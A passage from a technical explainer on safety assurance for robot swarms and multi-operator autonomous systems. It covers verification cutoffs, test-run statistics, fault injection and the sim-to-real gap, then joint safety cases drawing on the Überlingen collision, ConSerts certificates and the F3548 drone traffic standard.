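3. If it fails, the reason may be that the summary allows behaviour that no actual group could show. In that case, look for a cutoff, a group size from which the answer stays the same for all larger groups.
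4. If there is a cutoff, check every group size up to it.

For the alpha algorithm, the cutoff was three robots, and the algorithm can fail with three. If two go east and one goes west, the one going west loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. The algorithm can therefore fail in every swarm of three or more robots. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes and checking three robots took 15 seconds, while a direct check of seven robots did not finish in the time allowed.

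This result shows that a failure can happen, but not how likely it is. In a swarm of 100, one corresponding failure begins when 99 robots choose the same direction and the last chooses the opposite one, which practically never happens if they choose at random. An engineer would still want to know about it, but a swarm with such a flaw may be safer in practice than one that fails often.

The proof's assumptions matter even more. The robots were identical and moved at the same speed on a 5-by-5 grid, where a robot that left one side reappeared on the opposite side. The model had no collision avoidance, so any number of robots could share a square. This allowed the proof to cover groups of any size, but it also meant that the robots could never jam. The proof therefore leaves out crowding, which is one of the main reasons a group's size affects its safety.

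The search for a cutoff may also never end, because some systems do not have one. According to *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020), many lack one even for basic properties. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio asked whether there is a number of robots above which a desired group behaviour appears, a related question that suits swarms well. They applied their method to another rule for keeping robots together, the beta algorithm.

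*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, added probabilities and allowed several types of robot, with any number of each. Robots cannot join or leave during a run. No procedure can settle every question of this kind, and a property that fails in the paper's summary model may still hold in every actual swarm.

One of their examples shows why proofs for larger groups are worthwhile. Robots move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a position sensor that gives one of five equally likely readings, from two units too low to two units too high. A robot with a sensor stops when its reading is 20 or more, and signals the robots without sensors to stop too. As the number of robots with sensors grows, the probability that a robot without one stops in the wrong place rises towards 1.

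In a simplified calculation, each sensor has a one-in-five chance of showing 20 at position 18. A single robot with a sensor signals too early 20% of the time, but if seven robots have sensors, at least one signals too early 79% of the time. Extra sensors make this swarm worse only because one mistaken reading is enough to stop it. If the others waited until four of the seven agreed, the chance of stopping too early would fall to about 3%.

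Another way to keep proofs manageable is to split them. In *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019) first verified the design of each vehicle, then used the combined specifications to verify the swarm. Their projects covered large swarms of simple robots and small swarms of autonomous sea vessels.

### How much a clean record proves

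When a proof is out of reach, a team has to rely on test runs. If each run has probability p of containing a violation, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on violations per run |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
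| 1,000 | 0.30% |

Suppose that an improved cloakroom swarm completed 1,000 runs of 200 seconds without a violation. A ten-hour event contains 180 such periods. At 0.3% per period, the chance of at least one violation during the event would be 1 − 0.997¹⁸⁰, or 42%. To bring the upper bound for a whole event down to 1%, the team would need about 54,000 clean runs, which is as much simulated time as 300 events. (The calculations in this part are illustrations.)

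Even these figures hold only if every period resembles the ones in the test. At a real event, batteries run down, and robots do not return to the deposit area every 200 seconds to start again. A team should therefore simulate some events from beginning to end.

The runs also have to be independent. Five robots observed for 200 seconds count as one run, not 1,000 independent observations, because a robot that is stuck in one second is probably still stuck in the next. If the designers change the program after a violation, they have to restart the count, since the earlier clean runs tested the old program. If the simulator leaves something out, every run lacks it, so the bound may be far too low for the real swarm even if it holds for the simulated one.

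### Searching for rare failures

Random runs mostly cover ordinary situations, so adaptive stress testing uses a program to search for failures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) illustrates the method with Lee and colleagues' test of a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. The search program controls disturbances such as weather, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, and needs no access to the inside of the system. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and a larger reward the more likely the disturbances were. In the aircraft test, it searched for the most likely flight paths that ended in a mid-air collision.

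For example, if each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, a route to a blocked exit that requires three lost messages in a row has a probability of one in a thousand, while one that requires ten has a probability of one in ten billion. The search should return the three-message route, so engineers can fix the more likely problem first.

This method is best for finding problems to fix. The number of failures it finds is not a failure rate, because the program searches for conditions that cause failures. A search that finds none does not put an upper bound on the failure rate either, since it may have missed those conditions. Once the problems are fixed, ordinary random runs can estimate the remaining risk.

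Teams can also inject faults directly. The tests in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) are a useful model because they cover several kinds of severe failure. A simulated swarm, normally of 34 drones, had to hold a pattern while it lost 10% to 75% of its members at random, lost every drone in one region, had cascading failures, or had drones constantly leaving and joining. The hardest setting also dropped half of all messages. The simulator can repeat any run exactly, so engineers can replay a failure after changing the program to see whether the change helped.

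Fault tests should also include bursts of faults. Oğuz and colleagues tested their method for handling intermittent faults in a simulated swarm of 200 robots. The probability of a fault each second was 0.1, rising to 0.35 during a 20-second burst. Nearly all the robots kept formation until the burst and then gradually lost it, while a swarm without the method broke down even at the lower rate. A test at a constant 0.1 would have made the method look almost perfect. The researchers ran 20 trials, and even if none had failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 14%.

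Some safety claims depend on fault-detection rates that have not yet been tested. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) calculates that a drone swarm could meet a strict reliability target if each drone's safety monitor catches more than 99.91% of faults, but it leaves checking this figure to later fault-injection tests. By the same formula as before, a team would have to inject about 3,300 representative faults and see the monitor catch every one. The paper also notes that testing swarms with non-deterministic replanning is still an open problem.

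### Testing a mixed swarm

If the robots are deliberately made different from one another, the group has to pass its tests with that mix of robots. Hunt recommends rehearsing the whole mission, and for a mixed group the rehearsal includes checking whether the robots spread out over the area as the designer intended.

A team has to decide whether it is testing one particular set of robots or a method for choosing them. Suppose that each of 20 robots has a 10% chance of being bold. On average two are bold, but 12% of swarms have none and about 4% have five or more. If five or more bold robots crowd the exit, only about 43 of 1,000 random runs test swarms with that problem. Even if none of the 1,000 runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for those swarms is 6.7%, more than twenty times the bound for all swarms the method produces. The team can run extra tests of the extreme mixtures,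 or fix the number of bold robots so that those mixtures never occur. It should also test the mixtures that would remain after likely losses of robots.

Variation makes exhaustive checks harder too, because robots of different types are not interchangeable. A counting model of 48 identical robots with six possible states each has 2.9 million combinations, and dividing the robots into four types of 12 raises that to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. A designer who wants both variation and proofs therefore has a good reason to use a few distinct types instead of a different setting for every robot.

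### From the simulator to the floor

The reality gap is the difference between behaviour in simulation and behaviour in the field. In the cloakroom, real robots spent 1.6 times as long in the red zone as the detailed simulation predicted, and the amber zone held more than one robot for four times as long. Real robots can also do better than simulated ones. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), researchers moved learned behaviours from simulation to TurtleBot 4 robots, which have built-in collision protection that the simulator lacked. The real robots slowed down and turned away from one another earlier than the simulated ones. They did better on a task that required a controlled speed, and their performance on two other tasks hardly changed because the robots seldom met.

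The gap between simulation and real robots can help with one requirement and hurt another, so a team has to measure it separately for each requirement. Changing the hardware can create a new gap. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) treats moving a program from one robot model to another as a problem similar to moving it from the simulator to real robots.

*Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes making simulated robots deliberately worse than the real ones, and *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2025) applies this to robots that cost about $80 each. The team measures what the real robots can do, puts exaggerated versions of their weaknesses into the simulator, and adjusts both as tests continue. A behaviour that works for the weakened simulated robots is more likely to work for the real ones.

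In safety testing, the right way to make a simulator pessimistic depends on the hazard. Making the simulated robots slower than the real ones gives a cautious estimate of how long an exit stays blocked, but it underestimates how hard the robots will collide. A team may need a separate pessimistic simulator for each hazard.

Another response is to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The team draws many test situations at random, simulates all of them and repeats a random few with real robots. The estimate is then:

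real performance ≈ average of the other simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) in the repeated situations

Suppose that 2% of 1,000 simulated runs contain a violation. In 20 further situations, there is one violation in simulation and three with the real robots. The difference of two in 20 adds 10 percentage points to the estimate, which becomes 12%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to robots that handle objects, and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) also uses cheap simulations to supplement expensive real trials.

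The method saves real trials only if the simulator can predict which situations will go badly. When robots wander at random, two runs from the same starting positions soon diverge, so pairing them may help little. For this reason, the cloakroom researchers expected different results in any single pair of trials. The method is more promising for situations that strongly affect the outcome, such as a narrow exit or a crowded floor.

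It is also weak for rare violations. If neither the simulator nor the real robots have a violation in 20 paired trials, the correction is zero, but the true difference between their violation rates could still be several percentage points. The 20 real trials alone give an upper bound of 14% on the real robots' violation rate, and adding more simulations does not lower it.

A team with a budget for 30 real trials might therefore use 20 randomly chosen situations to correct the simulator and the other ten trials to recreate the worst cases from model checking and stress testing. It should keep the two sets apart, because including the worst cases in the average would make the swarm look more dangerous than it is. The team still needs to test the worst cases to see whether real robots get out of the doorway in time.

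## Making a safety case when several operators share the system

A team can test a whole group only if it has access to every unit, or at least to a faithful model of each one. In a coalition, usually nobody has that access. Suppose two contractors run driverless haulers in the same quarry. Each firm has a careful safety case for its own fleet, and each assumes that the other firm's haulers will give way where their routes cross. Both arguments are logically valid, but neither fleet gives way, so two haulers can collide while behaving exactly as their safety cases describe.

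### Why separate safety cases do not add up

German, Mitchell and Brownsword (2017), in *The “rise of the machine” and the need for a System-of-Systems safety*, argue that adding together the safety arguments for the parts is not enough to show that a system of systems is safe. McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, describe how machines in service can each work to specification but be unsafe in combination, perhaps because some come from other manufacturers.

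Often no one has the job of looking for safety problems in the system as a whole. Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems workshop 2020* notes that regulation often assumes there is a person or organisation to hold responsible. In many systems of systems, however, none of the parts has managers who are committed to the safety of the whole, and no one understands all of it.

Secrecy makes a shared safety case harder to write, even when people want to cooperate. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), who work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and other technology, describe an attempt to write one safety case for the navigation of an autonomous ferry. The team gave up on a single argument because it would have needed too many steps with too many links between them, and because the parties that shared responsibility were not necessarily willing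 to show each other all the details. The ferry was a single vessel, with far fewer interests to reconcile than a coalition has.

A joint argument also goes out of date quickly. Suppose ten contractors use a site, and each may be absent, present with its old software or present with its new software. There are then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. Cars already receive software updates over the air, but Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes assessing their automated functions during use as still conceptual.

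### Two instructions over Lake Constance

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner on its way from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft on its way from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at right angles near the German town of Überlingen, at almost the same height. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that coordinates with its counterpart in the other aircraft, so that one crew receives the advice to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, reconstructs what happened:

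1. The controller noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision, and they began to do so.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed. The Tupolev crew kept descending, although the copilot questioned this twice.
3. The Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision. The controller did not take in the message, partly because a third aircraft was calling him on another frequency.
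4. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

Either safeguard alone could have prevented the accident. BFU concludes that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. TCAS could reverse its advice when a crew did the opposite, but only under certain conditions, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. BFU found that these conditions were never met as the two aircraft descended together.

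The written rules did not settle which instruction prevailed. Many of them came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel:

| Document | Position on TCAS advice |
|---|---|
| ICAO rules of the air | Allowed pilots to depart from right-of-way rules, but did not make clear what they had to do |
| ICAO operating procedures | Left pilots their own judgement and full authority |
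| ICAO technical annex | Had a clear note on pilots who act against the advice, in a volume of mainly technical specifications |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it |
| Tupolev operations manual | Gave air traffic control the highest priority |
| US advisory circular | Was clear and unambiguous, but had no legal force for either aircraft |

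The Boeing's operator had based its training on the US circular. When the Boeing crew descended, their safety depended on the other crew also obeying TCAS, but the Tupolev's manual favoured the controller's instructions. Soon after the accident, the German broadcaster DW reported that both pilots seemed to have done what they had been told was correct. BFU later named the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS advice as an immediate cause, and the incomplete and partly contradictory rules as a systemic one.

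National requirements also differed. Europe had made TCAS mandatory in 2000, but Russia did not require it on domestic flights. The Tupolev crew had received TCAS training but could not practise in a simulator because the simulators lacked the equipment.

The neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe might have helped. Its controller received an automatic warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but technicians there had switched off the main phone system for maintenance. Zurich's manual required staff to warn neighbouring centres in such a case but did not assign the task to anyone, and nobody warned them.

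### Seven steps towards a joint case

A joint safety case argues that the group is safe, and not just each operator's own units. The order of the steps matters, because each one supplies what the next one needs:

1. **Draw the boundary.** The operators decide which machines, people, places and hazards the joint case covers. McGeorge and Glomsrud take up an example from Koopman and Widen, who study the safety of autonomous vehicles. Driverless taxis have often got in the way of emergency services. A boundary around the taxi, its passengers and nearby road users would leave out the patient waiting for an ambulance.

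2. **Name who holds the joint case, or record that nobody does.** The holder keeps the argument up to date and can say when it no longer applies. In the quarry, this could be the site owner or a body that the contractors set up together. If nobody accepts the role, each operator should know this, because it then has to keep its own machines safe without relying on promises that no one checks.

3. **List the interactions.** Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, suggest that system designers and safety engineers describe the links between systems, while each system's developers describe its inner workings. The list should also include connections that nobody designed as part of the machines, such as a shared road, a shared radio channel or the phone line between two control rooms.

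4. **Exchange assumptions and guarantees.** Each operator states what it needs from the others and what it promises in return, in numbers wherever possible. The holder then looks for assumptions that no guarantee supports, such as the two at the crossing.

5. **Agree rules for joining, updates and withdrawal.** A newcomer presents its guarantees before its machines enter. An operator announces a software update in advance and confirms which guarantees still hold. An operator that wants to leave says which of its guarantees the others will lose, for instance if its haulers have been relaying everyone's messages. McDermid and Parsons point out that regulators in fields such as nuclear power and aviation may want to review any change to an autonomous system before it goes live. The rules should cover maintenance too, and name the person who gives the warning.

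6. **Share incident data.** In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided in almost the same way as the aircraft over Überlingen, as Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, recalls. That was 17 months before the German accident. Operators who do not want to hand over complete records can agree on a minimum for every near miss, such as time, position, speed, software version and the messages exchanged. Their clocks have to agree, since half a second's difference shifts a hauler travelling at 10 metres per second by 5 metres.

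7. **Settle who investigates.** BFU led the Überlingen inquiry under international rules that existed before the accident. Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States took part through official representatives, and the purpose was to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Contractors in a quarry have no such treaty to fall back on, so they need to name an investigator in advance and promise access to their records. McDermid and Parsons recommend agreements with investigators and suppliers, and recordings that investigators can replay. The investigator's remit should include the links between organisations. *Final Report*, a later re-analysis of Überlingen, extended the scope of the BFU investigation and looked closely at how the controller dealt with the aircrews and with neighbouring centres.

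### One second or one and a half

Most of the work is in the fourth step, as a small example shows. Contractor A's haulers sometimes pull out in front of other vehicles. A's safety case assumes that other vehicles react within one second and leaves room for this, plus their braking distance. Contractor B guarantees that its haulers react within 1.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second, A leaves 10 metres for the reaction and B's hauler needs 15, so the gap is 5 metres short. (The figures in this example are illustrative calculations.)

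Neither firm would find this by checking its own work, because B keeps its promise and A's calculation is right for a one-second reaction. Once they compare the numbers, A can leave 5 metres more, B can shorten its reaction time, or B can slow its haulers to 6.7 metres per second near the crossing, so that they cover only 10 metres in 1.5 seconds. These remedies put the burden on different firms, so the holder of the joint case may need the authority to choose between them.

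A and B may give the same figure but mean different things by it. A may count from when its hauler sends a warning, while B counts from when its hauler receives it. If the message takes 0.4 seconds, B's reaction time counted from sending is 1.9 seconds, and the gap is 9 metres short. B may also mean that its haulers react in time in 99% of cases. With 1,000 encounters a day, about ten reactions a day would be late. A usable guarantee therefore states when the clock starts and stops, how often and under what conditions the figure holds, and which software version it covers.

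### Safety cases in modules

After abandoning the single argument for the ferry, McGeorge and Glomsrud divided the argument into modules and borrowed the idea of a contract from software engineering. A contract is a pair, K = (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions about the surroundings and G is a guarantee. A system satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A holds.

This definition explains the collision at the quarry crossing. Both contractors satisfy their contracts, because a guarantee applies only while its contract's assumptions are true. The joint case must therefore check the links between contracts as well as the contracts themselves. For each contract, an analyst asks whether the guarantee could fail even when every assumption is true. For each link, the analyst asks whether one party could keep its guarantee while the assumption that relies on it is false, as can happen with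 B's 1.5 seconds.

The ferry has to keep a safe minimum distance from obstacles. Responsibility for this passes to the motion planner, which makes four assumptions:

| The motion planner assumes that | Who guarantees it |
|---|---|
| It has a valid route and a safe minimum distance | The organisation that deploys the ferry |
| It receives all the estimated data on obstacles | The situational awareness system |
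| It receives all the data on the ferry's own state | The situational awareness system |
| The ferry moves as the planner instructs | The positioning system |

Every assumption has a guarantor, and one guarantor is an organisation rather than a machine. But the wording leaves a gap. If the sensors miss a kayak, there is no estimated data on it, so the planner can receive all the available data and still steer the ferry into the kayak. A tighter assumption would be that the planner receives data on every object above a certain size within a certain distance. McGeorge and Glomsrud published only an outline of the contracts, so the full versions may well include this.

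Contracts let a firm publish what it assumes and guarantees without revealing its design. However, McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that nobody can be sure the assumptions are complete without strong knowledge of the technology. They also think that emergent failures would be very hard to find without a model of which part has authority over what, such as the control structure in STPA. Rival operators would therefore have to reveal who can command their machines and when the machines may override those commands. McDermid and Parsons give the example of a vehicle that may override its remote operator to avoid a collision, which others would need to know.

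### Certificates that machines check when they connect

A written contract is of little use to two machines that are connecting for the first time. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are contracts that machines can evaluate themselves. Schneider and Trapp worked out how to specify them and turn them into models that a machine can use during operation. They took up the computer scientist John Rushby's proposal to move part of certification into operation, according to *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015).

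*WAP* (2021), a paper on "digital dependability identities", describes how the work is split between development and operation. During development, safety experts or an authorised body check the safety argument by hand and issue the certificate, as they would an ordinary one. But this certificate has several variants, each with a guarantee that depends on certain demands being met. When the machines connect, they compare one another's guarantees with their own demands. They can also use "runtime evidence", which is any yes-or-no check made during operation, such as whether a sensor is working.

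EMC2's *WP6*, from a European research project, applies this to a tractor and a baler, the machine behind it that presses hay or straw into bales. The engineers considered what could go wrong with the tractor's hydraulic valves. Because of a failed sensor, for example, there might be no flow when the baler needs it, or flow when nobody wants it. An invented certificate for a baler that can control the tractor might look like this:

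| What the baler may do | What it demands of the tractor | Runtime evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the tractor and open its own gate | Stops within 2 seconds of a request and reports its speed reliably | The sensor that watches for people behind the baler works |
| Open its gate once the driver has stopped and confirmed | Reports reliably that it is standing still | None |
| Nothing automatic | None | None |

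If the farmer connects a tractor that guarantees to stop within three seconds, the baler can't use the first variant and uses the second instead. The work takes longer, but it stays within what the experts approved. The same happens if the sensor fails during the work.

The two quarry contractors could use such certificates too. A's haulers might have one variant for vehicles that react within one second and another for those that react within two. When they met one of B's haulers, they would select the second variant and leave 20 metres, 5 more than necessary, because the experts had prepared no variant in between. More variants would waste less space but take more work to approve.

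The idea has several limits. As the EMC2 material makes clear, the firms need standardised names for services and safety properties so that the machines can compare a demand with a guarantee. If each machine's guarantee depends on the other's, neither takes effect. The check also doesn't test how the machines actually behave. If an update slows B's haulers to two seconds and the certificate still states 1.5, the haulers will pass the check even though they are unsafe, so a certificate should lapse when the software changes.

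Published evidence of use comes mainly from demonstrations. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos built a tool that generates the monitoring programs automatically, and showed that it was feasible in one case of robot-assisted manufacturing. *Overture*, a handbook from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute behind the approach, explains how a factory could recheck certificates whenever it regroups its machines, and says the approach has so far been known mainly from scientific papers. These sources show that the certificates can work, but there seems to be no published record of how often they prevent accidents or miss problems in everyday use by competing companies.

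### What existing standards cover

In 2019, ISO/IEC/IEEE published two standards related to its taxonomy of systems of systems (21841). 21839 covers what to consider at each stage of a system's life if it will belong to a system of systems, and 21840 gives guidelines for applying a general systems engineering standard to systems of systems. The three can help operators describe their arrangement and ask for information at the right time. But they are systems engineering standards, not safety standards, so a claim to follow them does not show that the combined system is safe.

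Kabir and Papadopoulos write in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* that safety standards mostly assume a hierarchy, in which someone can divide a safety goal among subordinate parts. This works for a car under ISO 26262, but a road full of connected cars has no top level from which to divide the goal.

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes a similar limit in car safety standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in components. A newer standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards that arise without any fault, for instance when a sensor reaches its limits. Burton and McDermid still see a need for a broader category, "systemic failures", which result from interactions between a system's parts or with its surroundings. This category includes failures of management and regulation. They also say that companies have to manage control over intellectual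 property and liability across a supply chain.

McGeorge and Glomsrud note that ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a structured safety argument for the product's whole life. A quarry contractor could use the standard for its haulers, but it would still have to find out whether its assumptions about the other contractors are true.

### Drone boats with one customer

These problems can occur even when the systems share a manager. In July 2025, the US Navy tested autonomous boats off California, including some from the competing manufacturers Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. According to Reuters, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, a boat from the other manufacturer hit it. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at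 high speed, riding over the other's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course.

A few weeks earlier, in another test, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain fell into the water and was rescued. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats.

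The evidence on the cause is weak because it comes from one anonymous source, and neither the Navy nor the manufacturers would comment. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and a paused contract does not prove that its software was at fault.

If the source is right, the accidents began where one supplier's work met another's. The Navy was in charge of the test and could have required any interface it wanted, so this was not a coalition. A joint safety case would have required someone to work out beforehand how the other boats learn that one has stalled, and who confirms that a boat's autonomy is off before anyone tows it. McDermid and Parsons recommend such a confirmation before staff recharge or clean an autonomous machine. The Navy may have had answers to both questions that failed in practice, and only a published investigation could show whether it did.

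### Are agreed interfaces enough?

Kabir and Papadopoulos think that conventional assurance cannot work for open groups of this kind, because nobody has authority over all the members and there are too many configurations to analyse in advance. They also object to certificates that experts prepare during development, because these cover only situations that someone foresaw. They instead propose a network of monitoring programs, one per system, that share information and work out during operation whether the group is still safe.

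The demonstration that follows is weaker than the objection because it leaves out the rival owners and endless configurations that make the problem hard. Three robots have to drill a hole in a workpiece, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot may have lost any of its three tools, and the monitor has to tell whether the current arrangement works, whether swapping tasks would help, or whether production must stop. It gave the right answer in all six reported tests. But with eight possible conditions per robot and six ways to assign the tasks, there are only 8³ × 6 = 3,072 combinations, which engineers could check in advance. A central controller assigns the tasks, and the "safety" requirement is that the robots can finish the workpiece.

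The Flash Crash is evidence that an agreed interface is not enough to make a shared system safe. The trading firms already shared one, in the form of the exchange's rules and message formats, and the feedback between their programs still got out of control.

The opposing view is that agreed interfaces and rules are enough. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* accepts that nobody can complete the safety case during development, but argues that systems can "meet as equals" and establish their joint safety when they connect. The Internet shows that independent owners can make a very large system work through shared protocols, although this is stronger evidence that such systems can work than that they can be safe.

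Überlingen supports this view. Two aircraft with unrelated owners met by chance, and within moments their TCAS units had coordinated instructions for one to climb and the other to descend. BFU found no sign of a malfunction in either unit. But there was no equally clear agreement about what the crews should do. In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This adds a rule to the interface and leaves the airlines as independent as before. It requires a body that can write rules for all of them, though, and many coalitions don't have one.

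Which view is right seems to depend on the hazard. An agreed interface is enough when a limit on the group follows from guarantees that each member can meet alone. For example, if every car in a line were guaranteed never to slow down by more than the car ahead of it, a dip in speed could not grow, however many cars joined and whoever made them.

Other limits apply to the operators' combined total. Suppose no more than six haulers may wait at the crusher, because more would block the escape road. If three contractors each promise to send no more than six, 18 could arrive without anyone breaking a promise. A limit of two each would work until a fourth contractor joins. The others would then have to give up part of their share, and somebody would have to decide how much.

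Unforeseen hazards are the hardest to cover, because no one knows which guarantees to ask for. The exchange's five-second pause during the Flash Crash suggests a partial answer. It applied to everyone in that market and did not depend on knowing what had caused the fall. The exchange could impose it without managing any of the trading firms, because they all needed the exchange in order to trade. The crusher's owner has similar power over the contractors. It can turn away any hauler whose operator has not supplied its guarantees, and it can stop accepting deliveries when too many haulers are waiting.

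## Flying drones of competing companies in the same airspace

Competing delivery companies around Dallas already share airspace through an agreed interface. Before a drone takes off, its company's computers exchange flight plans with the other companies' computers, without involving an air traffic controller. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises the companies and oversees safety, but says the industry manages the airspace.

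Engineers call this unmanned traffic management (UTM), and Europeans call it U-space. Each operator works through a service provider, whose software files the operator's plans and compares them with everyone else's. An operator can hire a provider or act as its own. Because the providers may be competitors too, they need common messages and rules. The Dallas companies use ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually called F3548.

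### How a flight gets its airspace

Under F3548, a flight goes through six steps:

1. **Describe the flight.** The provider turns the route into a chain of overlapping boxes. Each box has a position, a lowest and highest altitude, an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. The boxes are larger than the drone's path because they allow for errors in navigation and steering, for wind and for a late departure.
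2. **Find the neighbours.** The provider consults a shared directory, the discovery and synchronisation service. The directory holds only the approximate location of each plan and the contact details of the provider that manages it. It works with a coarse map, so it sometimes returns a plan that is merely close, but it always returns the ones that really overlap.
3. **Compare.** The provider gets the details of those plans directly from the other providers and looks for boxes that overlap in both space and time.
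4. **Change the plan if necessary.** F3548 deliberately leaves each provider free to choose how it finds a new route. Where the regulator forbids overlaps between flights of equal priority, the flight that was there first keeps its place.
5. **Register.** Every plan has a version number that changes whenever the plan does. These numbers prove that the provider checked against the current plans. If a neighbouring plan has changed in the meantime, the provider has to check again.
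6. **Fly and monitor.** The provider, or the operator by an approved method, checks whether the drone stays inside its boxes.

With this design, a company can keep much of its engineering secret. The need for this secrecy was one of the obstacles to a joint safety case. Competitors learn which airspace a drone will occupy, but only the drone's own provider has to know how well it can hold a course in the wind.

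### One conflict at a crossing

Suppose that flight A holds a crossing between 60 and 90 metres from 09:00 to 09:05. Flight B wants the same crossing between 80 and 110 metres from 09:04 to 09:09. The two plans share 10 metres of height and one minute, so B's provider cannot register its plan. (The figures in this example are illustrative.)

B has to remove the overlap in either height or time, but not both:

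- It can enter just after 09:05, a delay of about a minute.
- It can climb. F3548 counts a single shared point as an overlap in space, so 90 to 120 metres would not be enough, but 91 to 121 would. That barely fits under the 400-foot (122-metre) ceiling for these flights.
- It can descend to between 29 and 59 metres, closer to trees and roofs.

The delay shifts every later box on B's route, so it can be a bigger change than it looks. Suppose B planned to use a second crossing from 09:05 to 09:10, and flight C holds it at the same height from 09:11 to 09:16. After a delay of just over a minute, B overlaps with C. If B waits again, it can't enter until after 09:16. A one-minute conflict has then delayed it by more than eleven minutes, and climbing at the first crossing would have been better.

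A and C do not have to change anything, because they booked first. In normal operation, any chain of replanning therefore involves only the newest flight. It can spread to other flights when a plan that providers have already accepted has to change, for example because an authority closes some airspace or a higher-priority flight needs it.

The boxes also reserve airspace that is empty most of the time. A drone flying at 10 metres per second crosses a 100-metre box in ten seconds, but A holds its box for five minutes. At one height, five-minute slots allow 12 flights an hour and one-minute slots allow 60. An operator that can predict its drones' timing precisely can book shorter slots, but if they are too short, its drones will keep leaving their boxes.

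### When something goes wrong

If a drone leaves its boxes, its plan becomes "nonconforming". The provider adds a new box covering where the drone may go, even if it overlaps the boxes of nearby flights, and notifies the providers of those flights. If the drone returns to its plan within a time limit, the plan becomes normal again. Otherwise the plan becomes "contingent", and the drone can no longer return to it. The new boxes then cover everywhere the drone might still fly, which could be as far as its battery allows if the operator has lost control.

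F3548 specifies who gets this information, but leaves most of the decisions to the operators:

| Problem | What F3548 provides | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Two plans overlap before take-off | A check that finds the overlap | The operator of the later flight, or of the one with lower priority |
| A drone leaves its boxes | A warning and, if available, its position | The operator of any flight in its way |
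| A provider fails | Its flights cannot start | The operator, which keeps its drones on the ground |
| A copy of the directory fails | Other synchronised copies | The providers, which switch to another copy |
| A helicopter approaches | Nothing, unless an authority has reserved airspace for it | The drone's operator |

If operator A's drone strays into the path of operator B's drone, B has to get out of the way, although A caused the problem. That makes sense in an emergency, since A may have lost control of its drone. The TCAS units over Überlingen coordinated their evasive manoeuvres, but F3548 does not provide for such coordination, so two drone operators who react to the same warning might choose the same direction. Onboard systems could prevent this, but F3548 does not cover them.

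ASTM acknowledges that the safety analysis in its standard covers only the separation of participating drones by their plans, and is not a full safety case for any operator. Even that separation depends on how often drones stray from their plans. *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from a model of collision risk between boxes and works out what a conflict-detection service needs to keep that risk below a chosen target.

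### Who lets a provider in

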